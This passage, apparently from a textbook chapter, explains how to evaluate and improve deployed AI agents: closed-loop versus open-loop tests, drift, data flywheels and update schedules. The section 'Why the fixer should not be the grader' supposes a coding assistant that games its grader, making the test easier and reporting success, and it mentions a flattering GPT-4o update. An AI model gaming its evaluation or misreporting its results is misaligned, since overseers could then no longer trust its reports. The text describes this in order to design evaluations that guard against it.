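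The case shows drift and delayed feedback making each other worse, but their effects don't simply multiply. Suppose 70 assistants can each answer one request a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, they can keep up. If 80 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after 14 minutes a new request waits two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage. A one-third increase in requests has taken the system from almost no long stops to one for every new request. Waymo (2026), in a later post, said it had 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, when it had 3,000 cars. The other numbers in the example are invented.

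The cars' failures were not independent either. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving particular cars first. A remote assistant who treats each car as a separate problem could struggle to do this. In the formula, the failure rate would then rise with the number of affected runs.

No available data shows how the evening would have gone if the cars had been better prepared or their requests had been answered sooner. SFMTA also found it difficult to separate the cars' effect on the city from that of the power cut. Waymo has since begun marking blackout areas for its cars so that they send fewer requests, and the new alerts should let it respond sooner. In its filing, Waymo does not report a measured benefit from either change. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after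 dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in July 2026, and that some ran out of power. The traffic lights had not failed, so the incident did not test the changes Waymo made for blackouts.

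## Testing agents in a closed loop

The queue that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco grew out of the cars' own requests for help. A test that replays recorded drives one car at a time can't reveal a problem like this, because nothing the car does in the test affects what happens next. Researchers call this an *open-loop test*. For the refund agent, it would work as follows:

1. Show the agent a recorded conversation between a customer and an employee, up to some step.
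2. Ask for the agent's next action and compare it with what the employee did.
3. Discard the agent's action, add the employee's action and the customer's recorded reply, and move on to the next step.
4. Report the share of steps on which the agent and the employee agreed.

In a *closed-loop test*, the agent has to live with its choices:

1. Set up a copy of the shop's software with a known customer, order and payment record.
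2. Carry out whatever action the agent chooses.
3. Show the agent the result, such as a simulated customer's reply, and let it act again until it finishes or reaches a step limit.
4. Check the final records, for example whether the right customer received the right amount.

*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a closed-loop test on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 kinds of task on a simulated phone. Before each task, the software restores the apps to a fixed state and returns to the home screen. Every agent receives the same goals, and the step limit depends on the task's complexity.

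An open-loop test estimates the error rate ε on the expert's path, while a closed-loop test estimates J(π), the expected cost of a run.

### Two assumptions behind open-loop scores

*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) studies household robots that fetch and put away objects without being asked. An open-loop score, which tests a robot's predictions on recorded situations, is reliable only if the robot stays in similar situations. If the robot leaves a cereal bowl on the counter when the owner wanted it on the dining table, the kitchen no longer matches the record, and the robot's next prediction may be worse.

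The score also doesn't account for people adapting to the robot. Patel and Chernova imagine a busy person who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person has time to make a vegetable omelette instead. A robot optimised for the recorded breakfast may not fetch the vegetables.

### When each error makes the next more likely

Patel and Chernova use a simple model to show what can happen when the first assumption fails. At each step the robot makes an error with probability ε, which starts at ε₀. Every error adds k to ε, until ε reaches 1 and all later actions are wrong. The number of errors needed for this total failure is:

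S = (1 − ε₀)/k

If ε₀ = 0.05 and k = 0.05, S is 19. Over 200 steps, we would expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 errors in an open-loop test, because the robot's mistakes never alter the record. In a closed loop, the first error takes 20 steps on average, the second takes 10 more, and the third about 7 more.

| Errors so far | Current error rate | Average steps taken to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
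| 1 | 10% | 20 |
| 4 | 25% | 42 |
| 9 | 50% | 57 |
| 14 | 75% | 65 |
| 19 | 100% | 71 |

The robot then gets the remaining 129 steps wrong, for an average total of about 148 errors, almost 15 times the open-loop prediction. The quadratic bound of 2,000 errors is no help here, since the run has only 200 steps.

For the same values, Patel and Chernova's own theorem guarantees with 95% probability only that total failure comes by step 1,243, which is much later than this average. The bound is valid but very loose because the proof counts errors as if they kept arriving at the starting rate.

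The result also depends heavily on k. As long as ε stays well below 1, the expected number of errors in T steps is:

ε₀((1 + k)^T − 1)/k

With k = 0.005, this gives about 17 errors in 200 steps, and with k = 0.001 about 11, close to the open-loop figure. Developers cannot estimate k from an open-loop test, because the tester undoes the effect of every error before the next step. They would have to run the agent in a closed loop and compare its error rate before and after its own mistakes. The model also leaves out recovery, though the robot's error rate could fall again if the owner puts the bowl back.

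### Household robots with simulated owners

Patel and Chernova also tested two existing methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, in simulated homes. The robots tried to move objects before their owners did. The simulated owners followed recorded household routines but skipped any task that the robot had already done. One version of the owner used a language model to decide whether to accept the robot's action, undo it or move the object somewhere else. The other followed a script and fetched misplaced objects only when the routine required them.

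The F1 score combines the share of the robot's actions that saved the owner work and the share of the owner's actions that the robot made unnecessary. The table also includes GAP, Patel and Chernova's own method, and an "oracle" that knows the owner's future moves and acts one time step ahead. The last two columns show the number of actions the robot saved owners minus the number they took to undo its work, as a percentage of the actions they would have taken alone.

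| Method | F1, open loop | F1, language model owner | F1, scripted owner | Actions saved, language model owner | Actions saved, scripted owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 0.264 | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | 0.296 | −159.9% | 20.3% |
| GAP | Not given | 0.388 | 0.452 | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Oracle | Not given | 0.617 | 0.651 | 44.4% | 51.3% |

STREAK had the best open-loop score, but with the language model owner it created far more work than it saved. Part of the drop in F1 comes from the test itself. Even the oracle scores only 0.617 with that owner, because a robot cannot get ahead of several moves that happen in the same time step. That ceiling is below both open-loop scores, so the two kinds of F1 are not quite on the same scale, but it is too high to explain a fall to 0.216 or 0.002.

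### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Driving researchers have compared open-loop and closed-loop tests most often. The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the path a system plans and the path a human driver took. It penalises a car that passes a parked van on a slightly different line from the human's, even if both lines are safe. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in a 2023 competition on nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, the method with the best open-loop score drove poorly in a closed loop. It also cites a study in which a small network achieved leading open-loop results on a standard dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

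NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, scores what would happen if the car followed its plan for four seconds:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

NC is 0 if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. Either one makes the whole score 0. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap, C measures comfort and EP measures progress along the route. A plan that is perfect except for a progress score of 0.8 earns 11/12, or about 0.92. In NAVSIM's first version, the car plans once and other traffic follows its recorded path, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes it as an open-loop test even though it uses simulation.

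Wang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence. A car that finishes the route but runs a red light (0.7) and hits another vehicle (0.6) scores 42 out of 100.

Across eight driving systems, the rank correlation ρ between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Wang and colleagues report a ρ of −0.36 for the traditional distance error across seven systems, but the seven pairs of figures they print give −0.14. A useful error measure would have a ρ near −1. With so few systems, neither −0.36 nor −0.14 differs clearly from zero.

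Even the correlation of 0.90 is uncertain because it is based on only eight systems. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be between about 0.5 and 0.98. The same model's driving score can also vary by about five points between runs, which is more than the gap between some systems.

SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight, changed rank the most between the two benchmarks, coming third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly, but these can't be the full reason because, as they explain, the version of Bench2Drive behind these scores counts slow driving separately. Their more convincing explanation is that a cautious car loses little in NAVSIM by waiting for a gap in traffic, while in a closed loop it may block the road and never finish. Aggressive driving, such as cutting in front of another car, can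 look safe in a replay because the other driver keeps following the recorded path, but a simulated driver who reacts may brake or swerve into something else.

### Partly closing the loop

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, designed a compromise that became NAVSIM's second version. It tests whether a car can recover from small deviations without simulating a whole drive:

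1. The system sees a real recorded scene and plans the next four seconds. The test scores this plan and notes where the car ends up.
2. The system then plans again from a set of nearby positions, for which the researchers have prepared artificial camera images in advance. These positions lie up to two metres to either side of where the human driver ended up, and at intervals of five metres along the road.
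3. The test averages the second set of scores, giving more weight to positions close to where the system's first plan ended.
4. It multiplies this average by the first score.

Across 83 planning systems, scores from Cao and colleagues' test had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop scores on nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage test. Their test also needed a sixth as many interactions as the full simulation. But their closed-loop runs lasted eight seconds, which leaves little time for errors to build up. If a car misses a green light because it is slightly slow, the full effect may not appear for a minute or more.

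Simulating other drivers' reactions may matter less than expected. When *NAVSIM* (2024) replaced recorded cars with simulated ones that adjust to the car in front, the correlation between its score and closed-loop results hardly changed. That could mean drift from the recorded path matters more than other drivers' responses, or that the simulated drivers' simple rules leave out much of what real drivers do.

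Distance error is sometimes useful. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five systems on more varied traffic than the standard dataset contains. The system with the largest distance error also drove worst, although the one with the smallest error did not drive best. Wang and colleagues also cite research from Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models but not across different designs. Open-loop scores may therefore be more useful for comparing successive versions of one system than for choosing between rival systems. All of these studies compare open-loop scores with simulator results, so none measures how well either kind of test predicts driving on real roads.

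### Static and live tests of phone and web agents

Agents that operate phones show the same gap. A static test gives the agent a recorded screen and checks whether it taps where the human did. In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared scores on two such tests with the share of AndroidWorld tasks that agents completed. A straight-line fit to the static score explained only 47% of the variation in AndroidWorld success for one test and 40% for the other (R² = 0.47 and 0.40).

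In an ordinary static test, the agent's history contains the human's earlier actions, even where the agent would have acted differently. Lu and colleagues' "semi-online" test instead fills the history with the agent's own reasoning and actions, and ends the task at the first action that doesn't match the recording. R² rose to 0.93 with this test.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) later compared six models and found a smaller benefit, with an R² of 0.62 for a similar semi-online score and 0.48 for the static version. A static score can be badly misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched 56.7% of the recorded steps but completed 13% of the live tasks, while Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched 54.5% and completed 52%.

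The recordings account for part of the gap between static and live scores. There may be several good ways to open a phone's settings, but a static test accepts only the recorded one. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found errors in roughly 20% of the action types and screen positions in AndroidControl, a widely used set of recordings. After they corrected the errors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.5% on the recordings but completed only 7.8% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a live test. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 49.3% on the recordings and completed 27.0% of the live tasks.

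Static tests can also make an agent look worse than it is. *UItron* (2025) reports that, in Chinese phone apps, the same model consistently did better on live tasks than on recordings of comparable ones. In the static test, one wrong tap fails the whole task, whereas a live agent can press "back" and try again. The size and even the direction of the gap between static and live results thus depend on how easily an agent can undo its mistakes in the live environment.

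Live scores for the same model can vary widely. Yang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success on AndroidWorld from 7.8% to 15.7% by adding a summary after each step. Lu and colleagues list 22.0% for the same model, but 14.9% with their own prompt. A live score therefore depends on the prompt, tools and step limit as well as the model, so the shop should test the complete agent it intends to deploy.

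### Changing the environment on purpose

An ordinary closed-loop test can still miss drift if the environment follows the same rules from beginning to end. To find out how an agent copes with change, developers can introduce one:

1. Run the agent on a set of cases in an environment that stays the same.
2. Run it again from the same starting state, with the same cases, but change one thing partway through without telling the agent.
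3. Update the answer key from that point on.
4. Compare the two runs, batch by batch.

The change can affect a rule, a tool or the reward. The shop might cut the return period from 30 days to 14, make the payment tool return "pending" instead of "paid", or raise the penalty for refusing a genuine claim. Each kind of change needs its own test, because an agent that rereads the refund rules before every decision may still mistake "pending" for a completed payment. If the reward changes, the agent needs some feedback during the run to detect it.

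Suppose the shop shortens the return period and gets these results, invented for illustration:

| Cases after the change | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with the change | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 95% | 60% | 35 |
| 21–40 | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 41–60 | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| 61–80 | 95% | 91% | 4 |
| 81–100 | 95% | 91% | 4 |

*Detection* is when the agent first shows it has noticed the change, for example by reopening the rules and quoting the new limit. *Recovery time* is how long the gap takes to fall below a chosen tolerance and stay there. With a tolerance of five points, the agent recovers after 60 cases, but with a tolerance of two it never does. The *lasting loss* is the gap that remains, here four points. Adding up the gaps over all 100 cases gives 14 extra mistakes.

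Developers need to measure detection separately because an agent can notice a change and still follow the old rule, or gradually improve without being able to describe what changed. Runs in which nothing changes also reveal false alarms. An agent that checks everything before every action would recover from a change at once but would waste time on the many days when nothing had changed, so the test should count extra steps as well as mistakes.

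Testers should vary the timing of the change so that an agent cannot learn to expect it halfway through. They also have to confirm that the change took effect and that the agent could have discovered it, as the checks in *EnvOS* do. If a run ends too early, testers cannot tell slow recovery from lasting loss. In *AdaExploreBench*, the models were still below their earlier level when the episodes ended, so it is unknown whether they would have recovered with more time.

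Researchers can test driving systems on matched scenes with and without a change, as the recent benchmark Fail2Drive does. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that strong systems can perform much worse on the changed scenes and that an overall driving score hides these failures. These tests measure whether a system can handle a changed world, but not how quickly it adapts to a change in the middle of a drive.

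### Errors in simulated worlds and people

A closed-loop test is limited by the quality of the environment that responds to the agent. Cao and colleagues point out that 3D artists build most driving simulators by hand, which limits the simulators' realism and variety. Newer simulators such as AlpaSim reconstruct camera views with neural networks, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes the results as photorealistic. However, realistic images do not guarantee that the other drivers in the simulation behave realistically.

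Simulated people are probably the weaker part. In Patel and Chernova's tests, STREAK saved 20% of its owner's actions when the owner was scripted, but added 160% when a language model played the owner. STREAK also beat SLaTe-PRO, the other older method, with the scripted owner but lost to it with the language model. With the language model owner, the researchers had to limit STREAK to two actions per time step to stop its behaviour from diverging. Neither simulated owner could adopt new goals, so the tests did not cover the omelette problem. Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users should check whether the language model is a realistic stand-in.

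The shop could make a similar mistake at its refund desk by simulating customers who always tell the truth or who give up after one refusal. One check is to start the simulator from the openings of several hundred real conversations and compare how often real and simulated customers protest, give up or change their story. This would catch obvious errors, but the real conversations come from customers who dealt with staff or an earlier agent. To learn how customers respond to a new agent, the shop eventually has to try it with some of them, for example in a live switchback experiment.

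Li and colleagues list fidelity, or how closely a test environment resembles the real one, among the qualities that researchers have studied too little. An imperfect simulator can still be useful if its errors affect all agents about equally, because it may rank them correctly even when their scores are too high. STREAK and SLaTe-PRO show that this does not always hold.

### Cost and ageing tests

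Simulation is slow because each step has to wait for the one before. A 15-second drive with ten decisions a second requires 150 steps in sequence, whereas an open-loop test can process thousands of recorded scenes at the same time. According to Wang and colleagues, a closed-loop test in CARLA takes hours per model.

Live web tests take money as well as time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists results for Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 real websites. For ten of the listed agents, a single run cost between $171 and $1,610, or roughly $0.57 to $5.37 per task. The cheapest agent was also the most accurate, completing 42.3% of tasks, while the most expensive completed 39.3%.

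One run may not be enough to show which of two good agents is better. With one attempt at each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points. Giving both agents the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, and repeating the runs would improve it further.

Some teams decide live testing is not worth the effort. *PersonalAlign* (2026) relies mainly on recordings because many everyday apps won't run on a simulated phone. On real phones, somebody would have to check each result by hand, and results could vary with the app version or phone model.

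Tests also go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) notes that agents tested on saved copies of websites can't explore beyond the recorded route. It also notes that checks written for live websites can stop working when the sites change. Saved pages avoid that problem but look less and less like the current site. *WebRetriever* (2026) adds that even the live tests cover too few websites and kinds of request.

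A test can also lose its value because agents improve. All eight systems that Wang and colleagues compared on NAVSIM scored at least 99.9 out of 100 for comfort, so this part of the score no longer helps to rank them.

Any change to the refund desk's rules can make part of the test wrong. If the answer key still allows returns for 30 days after the shop has moved to 14, the test rewards the agent for accepting late returns. Updating the key fixes this but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, so the shop can keep the previous version of the agent and run both versions on the updated test.

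## Feeding failures back into training

A complaint or a failed test gives the shop one case that its refund agent got wrong. The developers then have to use that case to improve the agent without making it worse at others. A data flywheel repeats this process, much as DAgger repeatedly has an expert label the correct actions in states that the policy reached by itself. But a deployed agent rarely has an expert available to label each failure.

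### One turn of the flywheel

Suppose a woman receives a broken lamp as a present and writes to the shop. The agent refunds her, although her brother paid for the lamp. One turn of the flywheel would go as follows:

1. **Log.** The software records the conversation, the tool calls, and the versions of the model and the refund rules. If it leaves out the version of the rules, nobody can tell later whether the decision was wrong at the time.
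2. **Sort.** Staff merge duplicate reports and choose which failures to repair. Those that anger customers tend to go to the top of the list, while wrong payments may never reach it.
3. **Diagnose.** Developers find out which part failed. The agent may have misread the order, or the order search may have returned the wrong name. If they blame the model for a fault in the search, retraining teaches it to work around a bug.
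4. **Collect data.** They gather similar cases and supply the right answers. If all the new examples concern lamps, the agent may learn a rule about lamps instead of presents.
5. **Retrain.** They mix the new examples with old ones, since training on new examples alone can cause forgetting.
6. **Test.** They run the new version on the original case, on similar cases it has not seen, and on ordinary claims. If the test closely resembles the training examples, the repair will look more general than it is.
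7. **Redeploy.** They release the new version and watch the results. If they watch only claims about presents, they may miss new mistakes elsewhere.

If each step goes right nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of failures end in a working repair.

### Reactive and proactive repair

*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, argues that this cycle scales badly if each round repairs only the observed failure. It calls this a reactive flywheel and recommends a proactive one, in which developers look for the condition behind a failure, such as "the recipient is not the buyer", and repair the agent for every situation where that condition holds.

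Their mathematical model starts with an agent that fails in M different situations. In each round, the agent meets one of the M situations at random. If it still fails there, the developers attempt a repair, which succeeds with probability p_R. When s situations remain unrepaired, a round repairs one of them with probability p_R × s/M, so the next success takes M/(p_R × s) rounds on average. Adding these waiting times for every s from M down to 1 gives:

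Reactive rounds = (M/p_R) · H_M

H_M is the M-th harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem. Someone collecting picture cards from random packets finds new ones quickly at first, then waits a long time for the last few.

For proactive repair, the situations fall into K groups of equal size. A repair either fixes a whole group, with probability p_P, or fixes nothing:

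Proactive rounds = (K/p_P) · H_K

With M = 1,000 and p_R = 0.5, reactive repair takes 2,000 × 7.49, or about 15,000 rounds. The last 100 situations take up almost 70% of those rounds. With K = 100 and p_P = 0.1, proactive repair takes 1,000 × 5.19, or about 5,200 rounds. The two methods take equally long when p_P is about 0.035, so proactive repair would still be as fast if group repairs failed 96% of the time. The result depends heavily on the number of groups, as the table shows for the same M and p_R.

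| Groups (K) | Situations per group | Proactive rounds if p_P = 0.1 | Break-even p_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 290 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 10 | 5,200 | 0.035 |
| 500 | 2 | 34,000 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 75,000 | 0.5 |

Rounds are a poor measure of work, however, because in most of them the agent meets a situation it already handles and the developers have nothing to repair. Reactive repair takes M/p_R = 2,000 attempts over its 15,000 rounds, and proactive repair with 100 groups takes K/p_P = 1,000 attempts over its 5,200. If an attempt to repair a whole group takes more than twice as much work as an attempt at a single patch, proactive repair finishes in fewer rounds but takes more work in total.

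Chang and colleagues also calculate the backlog of failures that developers know about but have not repaired. With the numbers above, their formulas give a peak of about 250 failures for reactive repair and 230 for proactive repair, though proactive repair gets through its peak in half as many rounds. At p_P = 0.33, a value they use in one of their plots, the proactive peak would be about 70.

### Testing the assumptions

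The paper contains proofs and plots of these formulas but no experiment with a real agent, so the probabilities are illustrative. The model also relies on four assumptions that would not hold at a refund desk.

This calculation treats all failures as equally likely. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 situations are ten times rarer than the rest. Repairing everything reactively would then take about 94,000 rounds. Proactive repair would still take about 5,200 if each group contained one rare situation, because a common failure would prompt a repair that covers the rare one too. This strengthens the case for proactive repair, but only if the developers need to fix everything. The 100 rare situations cause 1.1% of the original failures, so a shop that patches failures as they occur will remove most of its customers' problems early. The developers of a car may need to fix the rare failures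 too, because one of them might kill somebody.

The model also puts each failure in exactly one group, although Chang and colleagues' own example, a fire engine parked across a motorway at night, involves emergency vehicles, flashing lights and poor visibility. If developers choose groups that have nothing useful in common, every situation is effectively its own group, and proactive repair takes 75,000 rounds, five times as many as reactive repair. The paper claims that the backlog would be no worse even then, but its formula gives a larger backlog whenever p_P is below p_R. The all-or-nothing rule, however, puts proactive repair at a disadvantage, since a real attempt might fix seven situations out of ten.

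Chang and colleagues propose finding good groups with a "test space", a map of the conditions that a task requires. Developers would build the map from written sources such as driving handbooks, with help from language models, and then place each failure on it. How to do this is mostly unsolved. The paper lists six open problems, including how to find all the relevant conditions and how to decide whether a weakness calls for more data or a different way of training.

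In the model, repairs are permanent. Chang and colleagues say that forgetting would affect both methods equally, but reactive repair needs 1,000 successful updates and proactive repair only 100. If each successful update brought back one old failure on average, reactive repair would make no net progress, while each proactive update would still fix a net nine situations. However, an update that changes the agent's behaviour in ten situations may do more damage elsewhere than one that changes it in a single situation.

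Finally, the set of failures never changes, which rules out environment drift. If one new failure appears every 20 rounds, reactive repair with the same M and p_R never finishes and settles at about 100 open failures, where repairs match arrivals. Group repair works well if a single change breaks many related situations, as a new return period would. If new failures are isolated, the group contains nothing else to fix, and a single patch is more likely to succeed.

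Chang and colleagues accept that patching failures individually makes sense when they are urgent, when the task has few possible errors, or when the failures share no common cause. Developers can also patch a dangerous failure immediately and look for related failures afterwards.

### The fire engine and the school bus

The paper's main example is two incidents with Tesla cars. In 2023, a Tesla hit a parked fire engine in a fatal crash. Chang and colleagues infer from the lack of later reports of such crashes that Tesla "likely patched" this failure. They cite a "potentially fatal crash" in 2025 involving the same system and a school bus as evidence that the patch did not cover a similar situation.

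The 2025 event was a staged test, as is clear from the title of the article they cite for it, *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (Dnistran, 2025). The Dawn Project (2025), a group that campaigns against Tesla's driving software, said in a press release that it ran the test in Austin, Texas, with two protest groups. According to Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe for U.S. Roads* (2025), the car accelerated to 25 miles per hour towards a school bus in the other lane. The bus driver switched on the red lights and extended the stop sign, and a volunteer put a child-sized mannequin in the car's path. The Dawn Project says the car passed the bus and hit the mannequin in all eight runs.

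If that account is accurate, the fault was repeatable and serious. But the example doesn't show that a patch failed to generalise. The car in the fire-engine crash was on Autopilot, according to the headline of the news report that Chang and colleagues cite, whereas the test used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a different Tesla product. An absence of reported crashes also doesn't show that Tesla patched anything.

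Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* reports that the Dawn Project had warned Tesla about the school-bus failure two and a half years earlier, which would be around the end of 2022. Even a purely reactive developer could have acted on that warning. Jalopnik adds that the software classified the mannequin as a pedestrian but did not slow down. Chang and colleagues' illustration includes "recognizing people" among the conditions to repair, but better recognition alone might not have stopped this car.

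### NVIDIA's internal assistant

NVInfo AI answers NVIDIA employees' questions about subjects such as benefits, company policies and finance. One language model, the router, sends each question to one of seven specialised parts of the system. Another rewrites questions into search terms, and the system composes an answer from the documents it finds. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) describe how they used feedback from the first three months after release. Employees rated 1,224 answers and gave 495 a thumbs-down. Judging by the weekly number of questions, they rated roughly one answer in twenty.

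The researchers traced 26 of the 495 bad ratings (5.25%) to the router. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part that handles public holidays. From 250 cases they read by hand, they estimated that bad rewriting caused about another 3.2%. In one case, the system expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning", but RESS stood for "Real Estate & Site Services". The remaining 453 bad ratings had other causes, which this round of repairs did not address.

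Diagnosing failures still required people, even when a language model helped. The model flagged 140 questions as wrongly routed, but only 32 were. Shukla and colleagues write that it detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, which is also the share of its flags that were false alarms.

They then retrained a small model for each of the two jobs, replacing a model with 70 billion parameters by one with 8 billion.

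| Component | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Time before | Time after | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 96% | 96% | 0.26 s | 0.08 s | About 270 questions from users |
| Question rewriting | 73.8% | 77.5% | 1.9 s | 1.1 s | 500 synthetic questions |

The clearest gain is in speed and cost. Without retraining, the small router scored only 14%, so it certainly learned the task from the training. But the test may not have been able to show an improvement over the old router. The right answers came from 32 corrected cases and 729 original ones, and 729 is also the number of answers that got a thumbs-up. If those are the same answers, the old router would automatically score about 96% (729 out of 761) because it produced them, and the new router's score would largely reflect how well it copied the old one.

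The repair to question rewriting resembles the proactive kind. Shukla and colleagues picked four typical failures and had a much larger model generate 5,000 examples from them and from company documents. The test questions came from the same generator, so the gain of 3.7 points may not carry over to questions that employees ask. The test had 500 questions, so the gain could also be partly luck.

NVIDIA staff made all these measurements, using NVIDIA tools that the paper recommends to other companies. The paper does not report whether employees gave fewer bad ratings afterwards. Even fixing both faults completely would have removed only about 8% of the bad ratings.

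### BlueLM-GUI's self-evolution cycle

vivo AI Lab puts more of the flywheel under automatic control. Each round of training for its phone agent, BlueLM-GUI, works as follows:

1. The current model attempts tasks on a cluster of hundreds of phones, with several attempts at each task.
2. Three automatic evaluators judge each attempt. One reads the phone's final state, for example whether a file exists. Another checks intermediate milestones, and the remaining one judges whether the whole sequence of actions makes sense. If the final state is unreadable and the other two evaluators disagree, a person decides.
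3. For each failure, the software first looks for a cause in the environment, such as a lost connection, then for a badly written task or evaluation rule. Only after excluding these does it blame the model, because a lost connection and a model that has lost its place can leave almost identical recordings.
4. The software turns the model's failures into new training material.
5. The lab retrains the model. It retires tasks that the model always completes, keeps those it sometimes completes, and sends the recordings of those it never completes for repair.

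The fourth step depends on the kind of failure. After an isolated slip, a stronger model rewrites the wrong action. The phone cannot return to that moment, so nobody can check that the new action would have worked. If the agent did well until the task became too hard, the software shortens the task. In an example from vivo AI Lab, the agent compares the price of headphones in two shopping apps but cannot buy them because the phone has no payment method. With the purchase removed from the task, the recording becomes a correct example of comparing prices. When an error keeps recurring, such as forgetting a price seen on an earlier page, the software generates many new tasks that require the missing skill. This is proactive repair in Chang and colleagues' sense.

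BlueLM-GUI completed 87.4% of the tasks on MobileGUI-VBench, compared with 82.3% for the best rival and 42.2% for the general model it was trained from. On AndroidWorld, it scored 84.9%, just below Qwen3.8-Max's 85.3% and 13.8 points above its starting model. vivo AI Lab measured these results and also created MobileGUI-VBench, partly from situations that its earlier models had got wrong. The benchmark therefore favours an agent trained to fix those weaknesses, which may be one reason why the gain there was three times as large as on AndroidWorld. The 5.1-point lead over the best rival is also uncertain because MobileGUI-VBench has only 150 tasks.

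A more controlled comparison started from one partly trained model that scored 74.9% on an easier set of tasks. It scored 73.9% after reinforcement learning on recorded attempts and 82.0% after the same method with live attempts. This supports collecting on-policy data, but it doesn't show the separate effect of repairing failures. The lab reports no scores from successive rounds or from a version trained without the repair step, so its results don't show how much the agent gained from its own failures. The lab says it trained entirely on real phones, but its technical details also mention emulators.

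### Why the fixer should not be the grader

Better grading alone can improve an agent. vivo AI Lab at first gave each attempt one overall verdict, and an attempt could pass by meeting any one of several conditions. The lab then switched to a list of conditions that all had to be met, and judged each attempt five times. An agent trained with the new grading scored 77.4% on MobileGUI-VBench, compared with 72.5% for one trained with the old grading. The old grading was lax and had presumably rewarded attempts that did not finish the task.

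The risk grows if the grader also wrote the repair. Suppose a coding assistant treats a closed case as a sign of a satisfied customer, and rewrites the refund agent's instructions so that the agent closes cases faster. If the assistant also grades the result, it will probably treat closed cases the same way and report success. It can also raise the score by making the test easier, which takes less work than improving the agent.

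*Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes Google's cycle for improving agents. A coding assistant prepares test cases, runs the agent, analyses its failures and proposes changes, which a person approves. A separate evaluation service grades the agent before and after the changes because, Melnyk and Dai warn, an optimiser that grades itself learns to game the metric.

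In their example, the agent plans trips and users change their minds partway through a conversation. The assistant used a simulator to generate 25 conversations, and the service judged that the agent had ignored the change in 21% of those it scored. In three of the four failures, the agent had stored the new details correctly but repeated the old ones in its final message. After repairs, the figure fell to 5%. Four failures at 21% implies about 19 scored conversations, so the improvement is about three conversations. That is too few to rule out chance, and Google was reporting on its own product.

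The separation in this example is also incomplete, because the coding assistant wrote the criterion for an ignored change and directed the creation of the test conversations, while the service only applied the criterion. There was a good reason to add a criterion, since in one failure the service's standard measure detected the ignored request but still gave the agent 0.80 because four other criteria had passed. Even so, a fixer that defines success can pass its blind spots on to an independent grader. Melnyk and Dai treat the grades as a guide to direction rather than as ground truth, and regard synthetic conversations as a starting point until real ones are available.

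An independent grader can also mislead if the fixer uses it too often. Suppose the refund agent handles 80% of cases correctly, and an assistant tries 20 changes that make no difference. If the grader scores each change on a different random sample of 100 cases, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. Someone other than the fixer should therefore choose a further set of cases, keep it hidden, and use it only for the final decision. The correct answers for those cases must also come from a different source than the training signal. OpenAI's user test of its flattering GPT-4o update lacked this independence.

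## Updating an agent after deployment

After a repaired agent passes an independent test, the shop still has to decide how often to deploy a new version. It can keep the policy frozen, retrain it periodically, for example every quarter, or let the agent learn continually from each day's claims. Frequent updates keep the agent closer to current conditions, but each one can introduce a new fault.

### How often to update

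A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose drift costs the agent d percentage points of accuracy a week, and each update restores what it has lost. If the shop updates every T weeks, the agent is on average dT/2 points below its best. Let c be the expected harm from one update: the chance that it is bad, times the points of accuracy it costs, times the weeks until somebody removes the fault. Then:

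average loss = dT/2 + c/T

The loss is smallest when T = √(2c/d). Suppose d is 0.5, and one update in ten is bad and lowers performance by ten points until it is undone. If the shop needs four weeks to find and undo a bad update, c is 0.1 × 10 × 4 = 4, and the best interval is four weeks. If it needs only a quarter of a week, c is 0.25 and the best interval is one week.

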